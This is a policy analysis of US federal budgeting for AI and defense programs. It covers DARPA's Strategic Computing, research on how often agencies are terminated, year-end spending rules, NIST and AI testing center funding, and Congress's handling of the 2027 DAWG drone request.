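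Besides Japan, other causes were the Reagan administration's increases in defense spending and the first commercial sales of *expert systems*, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. DARPA also tied the research to three military demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. These gave the armed services and Congress a concrete reason to pay for work on chips, computer vision and machine reasoning.

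The retreat was slower and had several causes. The self-driving vehicle made progress on roads but had trouble with shadows and rough ground, and expert systems were hard to extend beyond narrow tasks. The program's founders left DARPA in the mid-1980s, just as a new deficit-reduction law put pressure on federal budgets. In 1987, Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist who doubted the prevailing approach to AI, took over DARPA's computing office and sharply cut its AI work.

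Much of the effort shifted to powerful parallel computers, a field Congress supported with the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of Strategic Computing describes a program that gradually changed its purpose instead of ending in a single decision. An analyst tracking the program's total budget would see a much milder decline than one tracking only its AI projects. Similarly, the Atomic Energy Commission's stable budget hid large shifts between programs.

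### Surge, disappointment and cut

Punctuated equilibrium explains the American surge better than it explains either retreat. Competition with Japan turned AI from a research specialty into a matter of national strength, and planned funding rose by 90 percent in the second year. But the test of budget changes can't include the first year, because a percentage change can't be calculated from zero. The test therefore misses the creation of a program, which is one of the most important kinds of jump.

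After a budget jumps, new offices and laws are usually expected to protect the higher level of spending. The theory doesn't predict that disappointment and a cut will follow. After the jump in crime spending, attention faded without a comparable collapse. Strategic Computing fits the expectation only in part, because the money for advanced computing largely survived but AI lost its place within it.

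A simpler explanation is that the cuts were a proportionate response to failed experiments. Showing that officials overreacted would require comparing the timing and size of the cuts with the evidence available at each point. The combinatorial explosion was already known before Lighthill wrote about it, which suggests that Britain responded late. At DARPA, weak results had been accumulating for some time, but the sharpest cuts came with a new manager, whose judgment may have mattered as much as the results.

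Two famous episodes can't establish a general pattern, especially since they are famous because the money disappeared, but they do suggest how a surge might help cause a later cut. To get busy officials' attention, advocates of a new program need to make dramatic, specific promises, such as a vehicle that drives itself across a battlefield. Those promises then become the standard for judging the program, so useful but slower progress can look like failure.

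## Why funded programs are hard to cut or end

A budget that has jumped often stays high after public attention moves on, because by then people depend on the money. Congress can still end a program by not funding it. In 1995, a new Republican majority denied the US Bureau of Mines funding and closed it within three months, and more than 1,200 employees lost their jobs (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010, *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*). The same majority tried and failed to close the US Geological Survey.

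### What a cut would cost

Suppose a program pays $100 million a year to 50 companies. Ending it would cost each company $2 million a year and save the average American about 30 cents, so the companies have far more reason to lobby for the program than taxpayers have to lobby against it. Agencies also look for such allies. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, quote Herbert Simon and his colleagues, who argued in 1950 that an agency draws the power it needs to survive from legislators and the groups it serves.

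Jobs can protect a program in a similar way. If a weapons maker buys parts in 40 states, up to 80 of the 100 senators have a local reason to defend the contract, whatever they think of the weapon. The company may therefore spread its suppliers across many states even if a single factory would be cheaper. Jobs don't guarantee that a program will survive, though, as the closure of the Bureau of Mines shows.

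Multiyear contracts are expensive to end early because the government usually owes a cancellation payment to cover what the contractor has already spent on tooling and materials. Suppose a five-year contract costs $100 million a year and Congress wants to stop after two years, when the cancellation payment is $120 million. Stopping would save $180 million over the remaining three years but add $20 million to the next year's budget. A committee that has to meet a spending limit for that year may keep the contract. The Pentagon could face the same problem because it plans to start multiyear munitions contracts with one-time money, and the commitments could outlast the funding.

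Closing an agency also costs money. Carpenter and Lewis list severance pay, payments for unused leave, job counseling and relocation help for staff. Politicians may have to agree to other spending to win over the agency's supporters.

Legal duties can outlast the agency that carried them out. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining work. In 1996, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary told Congress that most of her department's programs would continue even if the department were abolished. She cited a Congressional Budget Office study that found an earlier proposal to abolish it would save only $3.5 million, by eliminating her own office and staff. O'Leary was defending her department, but her argument applies to any closure that leaves the underlying laws in place. Letting a program's authorization expire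 may not end it either, because Congress often keeps funding programs after their authorizations lapse, a practice that the National Taxpayers Union's *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs* criticizes.

These costs may explain why Carpenter and Lewis found that US agencies were less likely to close when the federal deficit was high. If closing an agency saves money only later, a government short of money has less reason to do it now. The pattern may not hold everywhere. A review by Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) in *Organizational Demography* describes a study in which heavy public debt raised the risk of closure under left-wing governments, while right-wing governments closed more agencies in normal times.

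### Counting the agencies that disappeared

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the first systematic count of how many government organizations survive. Of the 175 organizations inside federal executive departments in 1923, only 27, or 15 percent, had disappeared by 1973.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that this method favors durable agencies. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 appears on neither of Kaufman's lists. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the departments, which may be easier to close. (Lewis gives Kaufman's result as 27 of 421, but that total includes organizations founded after 1923.)

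The New Deal shows how much the method can miss. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen followed 63 federal organizations that started between 1933 and 1936, during President Franklin Roosevelt's first term. About half lasted no more than 12 years, so they opened and closed between Kaufman's two dates. Another 20 lasted at least 50 years, and few closed in between.

Lewis used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of abolished agencies, to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59 percent) had ended. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59 percent, but Lewis's article prints 62 percent.

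The studies cover periods of different lengths, so yearly rates are easier to compare. For every study except Kaufman's, the rate in the table is the number of endings divided by the combined years its agencies existed. For Kaufman's, it is the constant yearly rate that would produce his result.

| Study | Agencies | Ended | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 that existed in 1923, checked in 1973 | 27 (15%) | 0.3% |
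| Boin and colleagues | 63 created in 1933–36, followed to 2007 | 47 (75%) | 2.5% |
| Lewis | 426 created in 1946–97, followed to 1997 | 251 (59%) | 3.8% |

At Kaufman's rate, half of a group of agencies would survive for about 200 years. At Lewis's rate, half would be gone in 18.

### Which agencies close, and when

Lewis estimated that an agency's yearly risk of ending was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, since an agency's defenders then had no branch of government from which to block a closure. It was more than three times the usual level for an agency created when one party held both and later faced with the other party holding both. War also raised the risk, probably because presidents reorganize the government to fight.

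Agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. A president can undo an executive order without Congress, but abolishing an agency created by law requires Congress to act. The difference in how often the agencies ended is the best evidence that writing the AI testing center into law would help protect it.

Lewis also expected large agencies to be less likely to be ended, but he found little evidence of it. Having a separate line in the federal budget, his rough measure of size, made no clear difference in most of his estimates. Budget size also made no clear difference among the agencies whose budgets he could find.

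Party conflict explains the New Deal closures less well, because Democrats held both the presidency and Congress during 83 percent of them. Some of the organizations existed to provide emergency relief and lasted only about eight years on average, so they more likely closed because the emergency ended.

In Carpenter and Lewis's data, an agency's risk of being closed rose at first, peaked about five years after the agency began, and then fell. An older theory held that the risk is highest at the start and falls steadily as an agency ages and gains supporters. In Carpenter and Lewis's model, a politician doesn't know whether a new agency is competent and loyal, and learns mainly from rare failures such as a scandal or an accident. Because closing the agency is costly and hard to reverse, the politician waits for more evidence.

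The peak is consistent with the model, but also with a simpler explanation in which an agency's creators protect it at first, then leave office before it has found new supporters. The AI testing center, created in late 2023, will reach its fifth year in late 2028, around the presidential election.

### Whether a renamed agency has ended

Much of the disagreement about whether agencies survive comes from how researchers define an ending. Kuipers and colleagues describe two approaches. Researchers interested in political control count any deliberate change to an agency's structure, including a new name, as a kind of ending. By that standard, the Dutch air traffic agency ended in 1998, when the government renamed it and gave it a more international outlook. Researchers interested in institutions count an ending only when nothing of the organization remains. They would treat the Tennessee Valley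 Authority as one continuous agency, although it began with flood control and hydroelectric dams and later became a major nuclear power producer.

Lewis counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if staff and some of the work continued elsewhere, but not if it had only changed its name or moved whole into a larger agency. The National Biological Service is therefore among the 251 endings he counted, although most of its people and work moved to the Geological Survey. In *Does organizational adaptation really matter*, Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) also counted mergers and splits as endings, and found that 74 of 142 independent federal agencies had ended by 2011.

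These rules would produce different results for AI offices. The testing center has changed its name twice, which could count as two endings or none. DAWG absorbed the Pentagon's Replicator drone program, which counts as an ending under the 2016 study's rule but not under Lewis's if the program moved intact.

A count of closed agencies overstates lost funding when another office inherits the money, and it misses an agency that survives on half its former budget. Political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell came closer to measuring changes in funding by studying individual programs. They tracked all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003 and recorded cuts and alterations as well as eliminations, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. All three were common, and they happened more often when control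 of Congress changed parties. Eliminations jumped in Ronald Reagan's first year as president.

In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik summarized an estimate of how often programs end in their first ten years. A program had a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of ending or changing into something else, or 34 to 40 percent over the decade. Patashnik thought people believe programs never end because they remember Social Security and the interstate highways and forget the mundane ones that were shut down.

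The estimate shows how programs can be hard to cut in any one year and still often disappear over time. A program with a 5 percent yearly risk has a 95 percent chance of getting through the next budget intact, so anyone trying to end it this year will probably fail. Its chance of getting through 20 budgets intact is 36 percent.

### Spending money to avoid losing it

An agency that spends less than its budget also risks getting less the next year. Most federal agencies must commit their annual funds before they expire, and returning some of the money may suggest to Congress that the budget was too large (Chicago Booth Review, 2013). If Congress then lowers the agency's base budget, the cut carries over into later years.

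NBER's *Use-It-or-Lose-It Budget Rules* (2014) summarizes a study of year-end spending by the economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney, which covered 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009. The study found that agencies did 8.7 percent of their contract spending in the last week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times as much as in an average week during the rest of the year.

A year-end rush doesn't by itself prove waste, because agencies may sensibly hold money back for emergencies until September, and late appropriations delay purchases. In *Use it or lose it* (American Economic Association, 2017), Liebman and Mahoney therefore also examined the quality of 686 large information technology (IT) projects worth $130 billion, using ratings by the agencies' own chief information officers. Among projects from the last week of the fiscal year, 25.79 percent received one of the two lowest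 scores, compared with 3.04 percent of those from the rest of the year. Agencies may have harmed good projects by rushing them, or funded weak ones because they had money left.

Since 1992, the Justice Department has been able to keep some unspent money for IT, up to 4 percent of its yearly appropriations. It did 3.4 percent of its IT spending in the last week of the fiscal year, compared with 9.3 percent of its other contract spending. This is fairly good evidence that expiring money causes much of the year-end rush to spend. The evidence on project quality is much weaker, because only one of the department's 15 IT projects came from the last week. That project received the highest rating of the 15.

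Liebman and Mahoney used a model to estimate that an agency allowed to keep unspent funds could produce the same value with 87 cents as it does with a dollar under the current rules. But an agency would have little reason to save if Congress could take the savings or treat them as proof that the agency needed less money. Canada has a similar problem. Its fiscal year ends on 31 March, and Chicago Policy Review's *Expiring Budgets and Spending Sprees* reports that the minister in charge of its Treasury Board has called for an end to "March Madness", the rush to spend before that date.

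Money that expires at the end of the fiscal year probably favors buying AI over evaluating it. An agency can order software licenses or computing time in the last week of September, but it can't recruit and train a team of evaluators that quickly. NIST's AI work faces less pressure to spend by the deadline because its account can carry money forward, but a budget examiner could cite the balance left over from fiscal 2025 as a reason to refuse an increase.

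### NIST's laboratories, earmarks and manufacturing centers

NIST's budget shows which kinds of spending legislators protect. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from Gates and Szakal.

| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested | 2027 House committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programs | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Earmarks in the research account | 0 | 405.3 | 0 | 274.6 |
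| Research account, total | 857.2 | 1,249.2 | 729.2 | 1,000.0 |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 175.0 | 175.0 | 0 | 175.0 |

NIST's main research account grew by 46 percent in fiscal 2026, but money for its own laboratories fell by 1.6 percent. Earmarks for outside projects more than accounted for the increase, so the account's growth does not mean that Congress expanded NIST's own research.

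The Manufacturing Extension Partnership helps pay for centers that advise small and medium-sized manufacturers. Every state and Puerto Rico has one, so every senator has a center in their home state. The program averages about $3.4 million per center, while it costs each American about 50 cents a year.

President Trump's fiscal 2027 request cut the program to zero, saying it had failed to help American manufacturers compete globally. His nominee for NIST director, Arvind Raman, had supported it at a Senate hearing in March, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). Trump's first administration also tried to end the federal funding, but Congress kept it going. The House committee has restored all $175 million, although the final bill could still change that.

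The committee treated NIST's laboratories differently, cutting their budget by $118.5 million, or 14 percent, from fiscal 2026. It gave them $3.8 million less than the president had requested. The same bill contained $274.6 million in earmarks, less than half of which would have covered the cut. NIST's main campuses are in Maryland and Colorado. Companies everywhere rely on its measurements, but few would notice a smaller laboratory budget right away.

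This pattern fits the argument about organized beneficiaries but doesn't prove it. Committee members may believe that the centers work, and the advisers' customers aren't the only people who want more manufacturing. Still, the laboratories' usefulness didn't protect them, and a general wish to save money or to support NIST doesn't easily explain the committee's choices.

An earmark also protects funding much less than a continuing program does. The full-year stopgap for fiscal 2025 eliminated NIST's earmarks but kept the manufacturing program's $175 million. A university that receives an earmark for a laboratory has to persuade legislators again the next year. Legislators remain interested in funding such projects, however. For fiscal 2026, a House subcommittee proposed nearly $273 million for them in NIST's research account, MeriTalk reported, and the House committee's figure for fiscal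 2027 is almost the same.

### Who would defend AI programs

Large capability programs can acquire the same kinds of defenders. A data center needs land, electricity, a construction company and a chip supplier, and a drone program needs factories and leased sites. The fiscal 2027 request includes $1.2 billion for AI at the Energy Department, partly to support seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. Once the machines are running, scientists at many universities plan their work around them, and legislators from Illinois and Tennessee, where the laboratories are, have a local reason to fund the upkeep.

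Safety work produces fewer such ties. The budget request for the AI testing center would raise its funding from $11 million to $28 million, mostly to employ experts in one agency. If a test prevents an accident, the people it saved won't know, so they can't write to Congress about it. The closest precedent may be the Office of Technology Assessment, a small expert staff that advised Congress on science and technology from 1972. The Republican majority abolished the office in 1995, saying it wanted to trim Congress's own budget. Many members also resented the office's expansion into subjects such as health care.

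But some organized groups do want AI testing. In October 2024, more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to write the testing center into law by the end of the year. Government tests can reassure a company's customers, and one federal center may be easier to deal with than 50 state regulators. These companies have far more money and access than the small manufacturers who use NIST's advice centers. But Congress didn't pass the law that year, and the center's budget stayed small.

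The companies' support also has limits, because the center tests their products. A developer may welcome voluntary tests that help it find security flaws, but oppose a test that could delay a release. The developer's lobbying could therefore increase the center's budget while narrowing what the center does.

The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, is another partial exception. Like AI testing, much of its work prevents harm, so nobody sees what it averted. For fiscal 2026, the White House tried to cut roughly $490 million from its budget of about $3 billion, but Congress resisted, and the proposed cuts shrank to between $130 million and $300 million. CISA works with state and local governments and with companies that run essential services such as power grids, so it has outside partners who can speak up for it. For fiscal 2027, the White House proposed cutting about $707 million and eliminating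 the offices that handle those relationships.

Contractors may also fight harder to protect their income than to protect a program's purpose. The Pentagon's Strategic Computing program kept much of its funding for advanced computing after its AI projects lost their funding. A company with a contract for AI data centers could likewise accept a switch to other computing work if the government kept paying for the buildings and machines.

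## Defense: the 2027 request for autonomous weapons

In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years. She wanted cheap, expendable drones to offset China's advantage in ships and missiles. The Pentagon secured about $500 million for Replicator in fiscal 2024, partly by asking Congress for permission to shift existing funds, and planned a similar sum for fiscal 2025.

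Replicator had no permanent office and no long-term budget line. Hicks led the group that chose the drones, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys from commercial technology companies, managed the work. The military services were supposed to keep buying and maintaining the drones with their own money. This arrangement let Hicks start without waiting for a new budget cycle, but no service had planned its future budgets around the drones, and she left office in January 2025. By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had received hundreds of drones instead of thousands. Some of the delay was technical. Certain models were unreliable or slow to build, and drones from different companies were hard to operate together.

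DAWG absorbed Replicator in late 2025. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* reports that DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. That is less than half of what the Pentagon had planned for Replicator in a typical year.

### A request 242 times as large

For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for DAWG, 242 times its 2026 budget. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, pointed out that this was more than the $52.8 billion request for the entire Marine Corps. Only $1 billion was in the regular budget, and the other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation law that Congress hadn't passed.

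The multiple is somewhat misleading, because it compares one year's money with what may be five years' worth. Todd Harrison, a defense budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* that the Pentagon planned to spread the $53.6 billion over five years. He thought the department could ask for $10 billion in the first year "and not really change their plan at all". If the $53.6 billion is spread evenly over the five years, the request comes to about $11.7 billion for the first year, still 52 times the 2026 figure.

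Little of the increase in DAWG's request came from moving existing drone programs into it. DAWG's request grew by about $54 billion from fiscal 2026, while the Pentagon's request for drones and counter-drone weapons grew by about $58 billion.

Companies deciding whether to build factories would want to know how long the money would last, and the signs were mixed. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said the Pentagon had used reconciliation partly for one-time increases. But the Pentagon was also planning a permanent command for autonomous warfare. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) told contractors that such a command would create "sustained demand", although it warned that nearly all the new money depended on reconciliation.

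### Replies from Congress

In June, the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) listed $1 billion for DAWG, the same amount as the regular request. It also provided $216 million for the Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to makers of critical technology. The Pentagon had requested that amount in the regular budget and another $20 billion through reconciliation. In both cases, the committee funded the regular request and left the rest to a reconciliation bill that might not pass.

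House Republican appropriators called the military funding strategy "risky and uncoordinated" (Raw Story, *House GOP blasts Trump's 'risky' military funding strategy as Pentagon crisis deepens*, 2026). Susan Collins and Mitch McConnell, the two senators with the most influence over defense appropriations, doubted that another reconciliation bill would pass (Insinna, *'Not an option'*, 2026). In July, House leaders tried a smaller package with $73 billion for defense and intelligence. Senate defense hawks resisted it because they wanted much more money, according to Sivak and Touchberry (*Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push*, 2026).

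In November, Senate appropriators moved some of the one-time requests into the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the bill, lists "additional discretionary funding of $3 billion" for DAWG. The summary doesn't give a total for DAWG, but it would be $4 billion if the committee also kept the $1 billion from the regular request.

The summary gives a total of $6.2 billion for all drone and counter-drone work, including the $3 billion for DAWG and another $2 billion for a task force that defends against drones. This total doesn't settle whether the $3 billion is all of DAWG's funding or an addition to it. The House bill provides $1 billion for DAWG and $1.4 billion for the task force. If the Senate had added its $5 billion to those amounts, the total would be $7.4 billion, so either the $6.2 billion counts only additions or the Senate kept less of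 the original request. It is safe to say only that DAWG would get at least $3 billion and probably $4 billion.

DAWG might control even less than that. The committee said it had spread the drone and counter-drone funds across the military services, so some of the money may go to the Army, Navy or Air Force to spend on DAWG's behalf.

| Stage | Amount for DAWG | Multiple of fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
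| Fiscal 2026, received | $225.9 million | 1 |
| Fiscal 2027, regular request | $1 billion | 4.4 |
| Fiscal 2027, full request | $54.6 billion | 242 |
| Fiscal 2027, House appropriators | $1 billion | 4.4 |
| Fiscal 2027, Senate appropriators | $3 billion or $4 billion | 13 or 18 |

In the autumn, DAWG's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, told an industry conference that he didn't know whether he would get the full request. Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’* reported that his greatest concern was that the program would lose momentum "if we don't get something". He seemed especially worried about his work on common standards. Soldiers at one exercise had told him they were operating six to eight kinds of drones, each requiring different skills, and he wanted to reduce that to one or two. He wouldn't describe the programs at stake, because all of DAWG's systems are classified.

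The reconciliation bill then lost support. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said on 18 November that $350 billion would not happen, according to The Hill's *Top Republican says $350 billion defense reconciliation topline is 'not gonna happen'* (2026). Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that he was open to a smaller bill, but only to fill what he called the hole that operations in Venezuela and Iran had made in the defense budget. Such a bill would do little to fund DAWG. Many Republicans also didn't want to spend their last weeks in control of Congress adding to the national debt, according to Santaliz's *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (2026).

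### Turning one-time money into a base

The Senate bill moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee argued that manufacturers invest in new capacity when they can see steady demand. If a drone factory needs seven years of orders to pay for itself, a company may not build one to fill a single huge order. It might instead run its existing factory overtime, charge more and take longer to deliver.

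The committee's other complaint, that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous year's $150 billion in reconciliation money, was soon out of date. By the start of fiscal 2027, the Pentagon had committed $142 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized a Breaking Defense report. Uncommitted money faced an automatic 8.3 percent cut, which would have taken about $6 billion if the Pentagon had still held $75 billion. It apparently committed some $67 billion in the last few months before the deadline, which looks like the year-end rush that economists have found in ordinary contracts. The Pentagon can evidently commit one-time money quickly when it has a reason to, but that doesn't show it chose well.

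Regular money would also give DAWG a base for negotiating later years' budgets. But a $4 billion base growing 5 percent a year would provide about $22 billion over five years, and the total wouldn't pass the $53.6 billion lump sum the Pentagon wanted until the eleventh year. A program that needs to buy many drones soon would be better off with the lump sum, provided Congress passes it.

The Senate did far more to establish regular funding for munitions than for drones. It put $40.6 billion into new multiyear contracts for nine missiles and interceptors, which is 93 percent of the $43.4 billion the administration had requested for such contracts as one-time money. DAWG's additional $3 billion is less than 6 percent of its reconciliation request. The committee's case for steady funding applies equally to drones, so something else must explain the difference. The missiles are in production,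 have known prices and had run low during the fighting with Iran, whereas DAWG wanted more than the Marine Corps budget to buy classified systems that would change as the technology did.

The committee recommended about $92 billion more for its priorities, including the $69 billion, than the president's regular request did. Its total was still $25 million below that request of $1.073 trillion, so it must have taken roughly $92 billion from other parts of the request.

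Some of that money came from shipbuilding. The Senate bill would pay for several ships in installments, including three submarines and two amphibious ships, explicitly to free money for munitions and other urgent needs in fiscal 2027. It provides $42 billion for shipbuilding, compared with $56.7 billion in the House bill. The Navy would need the remaining installments in later years, when they would compete for money with the new base funding for munitions and drones.

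The munitions contracts create a similar problem. The committee warned that multiyear contracts tie up a growing share of the budget and make it harder for the Pentagon to adapt. If a new drone proved better in 2029 than one of the nine missiles, the Pentagon might have to pay a cancellation charge before it could spend that missile's money on the drone.

### The request for sovereign AI infrastructure

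The $46 billion "sovereign AI arsenal", mostly computing infrastructure, did even worse than DAWG. The whole sum was requested through reconciliation, so the House appropriators had no regular budget request to approve. In their summary, they promise "maximum support" for applied AI and five other technology areas but don't list a sum for the computing program.

The Senate bill could have covered only a small part of the AI request. The multiyear munitions contracts, the additional money for DAWG, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters total about $59 billion. If all of those items count toward the nearly $69 billion that the Senate moved, at most about $10 billion remains for everything else, less than a quarter of the AI request.

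The largest single federal request for AI computing depended on reconciliation, the least reliable part of the budget process. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no reconciliation law to fund the program, and the regular spending bills included nowhere near the full amount. The Pentagon could still pay for computers from other accounts or request the money again.

### Where things stood in December

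*Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported on 7 December that the White House had given up on passing the $350 billion as a single Republican bill. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, still hoped to reach a $1.5 trillion defense budget in "two chunks", one before the end of the year and one in 2027. Democrats are due to take control of the House on 3 January. In *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026), Harrison put the chance that Congress would approve even the regular $1.15 trillion at "zero".

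The Pentagon's most urgent request by then was $45 billion for munitions. Senators were discussing a deal that would fund munitions and bar offensive operations against Iran without congressional approval.

The stopgap measure the House Appropriations Committee released on 8 December doesn't contain a full-year defense bill. House Republicans planned to extend funding to 19 March. Under the usual formula, DAWG would get about $105 million for the 170 days from 1 October to that date, unless Congress made an exception for it. The usual ban on new programs would also apply to DAWG. Newsroom America, citing Breaking Defense, reported that the ban was already delaying more than 150 military projects in October.

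Replicator had lacked a permanent organization, and the Pentagon was preparing one. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to combine drone purchases and operations under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin operating by 1 October. The Senate's defense policy bill would permit such a command, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, the planners said, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

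That would get the command started but leave it easier for a later secretary to undo. Myers reported in October that its start-up money was also supposed to come from the reconciliation bill. Replicator had two years of funding but no permanent organizational home. The new command could provide one, but with very little money.

### Who chose the number

There is little evidence that DAWG's staff chose the figure, so budget maximization may not explain the request, even though DAWG stood to gain more than an office its size could normally hope for. President Trump had called for a $1.5 trillion defense budget before the Pentagon published its detailed request. Rosenberg and Rainey report that Linda Bilmes, a budget specialist at Harvard, thought the total "didn't have any grounding in actual military need".

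Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told lawmakers that the service had decided to cut the E-7, a radar aircraft, when officials were planning for an $890 billion Pentagon budget. The larger budget then gave the service room to restore it. DAWG's request may have grown in the same way, with officials looking for promising uses for a total that the president had already chosen. This explanation is plausible but can't be confirmed, because the public record doesn't include DAWG's original request to its superiors.

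The theory better explains how the department bargains. In the model, an agency gains by hiding what it would do if its sponsor refused its request. Byron Callan, an analyst at Capital Alpha Partners, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Pentagon officials were almost certainly drafting fallback plans but had no reason to reveal them, because legislators would then feel comfortable skipping reconciliation.

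In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that without reconciliation the Pentagon would consider giving up some "exquisite weapons and systems" to protect drone funding. "How much of those are we willing to sacrifice," he asked (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). He may have been describing sensible planning, but expensive weapons support jobs in many districts, so the remark also gave legislators a reason to vote for reconciliation. It didn't produce the votes. Marks's plea for "something" was also far from an all-or-nothing offer.

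### Increments, jumps and wars

Incrementalism fits the totals better than it fits DAWG. Both committees stayed very close to the president's regular total and made modest changes to funding for established weapons. A Congressional Research Service (2026) study found that, for selected weapon systems, the House proposed authorizing $1.7 billion more than the Pentagon's regular request, while House appropriators proposed $3.2 billion less. The Senate Armed Services Committee matched the request.

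But the theory predicts a small increase over last year's sum, and even the House's $1 billion would be 343 percent more than DAWG received in 2026. Some scholars count a rise of 20 percent as a punctuation. The comparison with 2026 needs some care, because a new office can easily double or triple its budget without much effect on the department. The House amount is only about twice what the Pentagon had planned for Replicator in a year, though that would still be well past the 20 percent threshold.

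Punctuated equilibrium gives the best account of the sequence. The theory predicts that resistance grows at the later stages of policymaking, and DAWG's multiple shrank from 242 in the request to between 4 and 18 in the committee bills. Under a stopgap it would be about 1. Reconciliation was supposed to reduce that resistance by removing the need for 60 votes in the Senate, though it required almost complete Republican unity in the House, where the party had only a vote or two to spare. But a padded request would shrink in the same way, so the pattern doesn't prove that resistance was the cause.

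None of these theories explains why officials wanted so many drones. Marks and Hegseth both pointed to Ukraine, where cheap drones have become central to the fighting. Marks also cited the American campaign against Iran and the danger that a $100,000 drone could hit a $2 billion ship. At those prices, an enemy could lose thousands of drones for each ship it hit and still spend less than the ship cost.

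The timing of the request counts against the simpler account that military planners saw the evidence and responded in proportion. Drones had been important in Ukraine since 2022, yet the Pentagon's main program for fielding them quickly had less money in fiscal 2026 than Replicator had in 2024. The request then rose 242-fold in one year. Punctuated equilibrium would predict a sudden response after years of evidence, but it couldn't have predicted that the response would come in 2026.

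The war with Iran also worked against DAWG. It strengthened the case for cheap drones, but it used up missiles that the Pentagon then had to replace. In May, Hurst estimated that the conflict had cost about $29 billion, not including repairs to damaged bases. In December, when legislators looked for defense money they could agree on, they discussed munitions. A war can therefore strengthen the case for a new weapons program while creating expenses that compete with it for funding.

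### Old weapons and new ones

Michael's trade-off would be unusual if the Pentagon carried it out. The services' shares of the defense budget have been fairly stable for decades, which is one reason to doubt that new technology quickly displaces old weapons. From the mid-1970s until 2001, the Army received roughly a quarter of the budget, while the Navy (including the Marine Corps) and the Air Force each received about 30 to 35 percent, with small changes in most years. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan later raised the Army's share for a time.

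The mid-1950s were an exception. President Eisenhower relied heavily on nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union, and the Air Force, which flew the bombers, received nearly half of the defense budget, while the Army's share fell sharply. A new technology can therefore change how the budget is divided among the services, at least when a president builds the whole military strategy around it.

The Senate's 2027 bill would give the services the following amounts for weapons purchases and research, the parts of the budget where new technology should have the most effect.

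| Fiscal 2027, Senate committee | Purchases | Research | Share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | $61.3 billion | $19.4 billion | 17% |
| Navy | $113.4 billion | $29.9 billion | 29% |
| Air Force | $78.9 billion | $67.4 billion | 30% |
| Everything else | $32.0 billion | $86.3 billion | 24% |

These shares aren't comparable with the historical ones, which include pay and operations, but they show how much research money now lies outside the three big services' accounts. The Pentagon put DAWG's request outside those accounts too, in a department-wide one. That let officials propose a very large drone program without asking any service to give up money. Once reconciliation failed, funding anything close to the full plan required taking money from someone else.

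A service's share of the budget can stay stable while its weapons change. The Air Force could replace every bomber with drones and keep its 30 percent. Individual programs are better evidence, and in 2027 Congress was still protecting many older ones. The House bill contains $81 million to restore four U-2 spy planes, a type that first flew in 1955, and blocks the Air Force from retiring more than two. The Senate added $1.4 billion for eight C-130J transport planes for the Air National Guard. It also added about $4.1 billion for 25 more F-35s, more than it added for DAWG.

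Callan's explanation was that programs like DAWG's "don't employ a lot of people who vote", while production lines in Texas, California and other states do. The Army had a similar experience after its leaders announced plans in 2025 to stop buying several weapons they considered outdated, including the Gray Eagle drone. The Congressional Research Service warned that the plans could affect local defense industries. The House's 2027 bill nevertheless has $240 million for a newer version of the Gray Eagle for the National Guard, so drones can also keep support in Congress after military leaders call them outdated.

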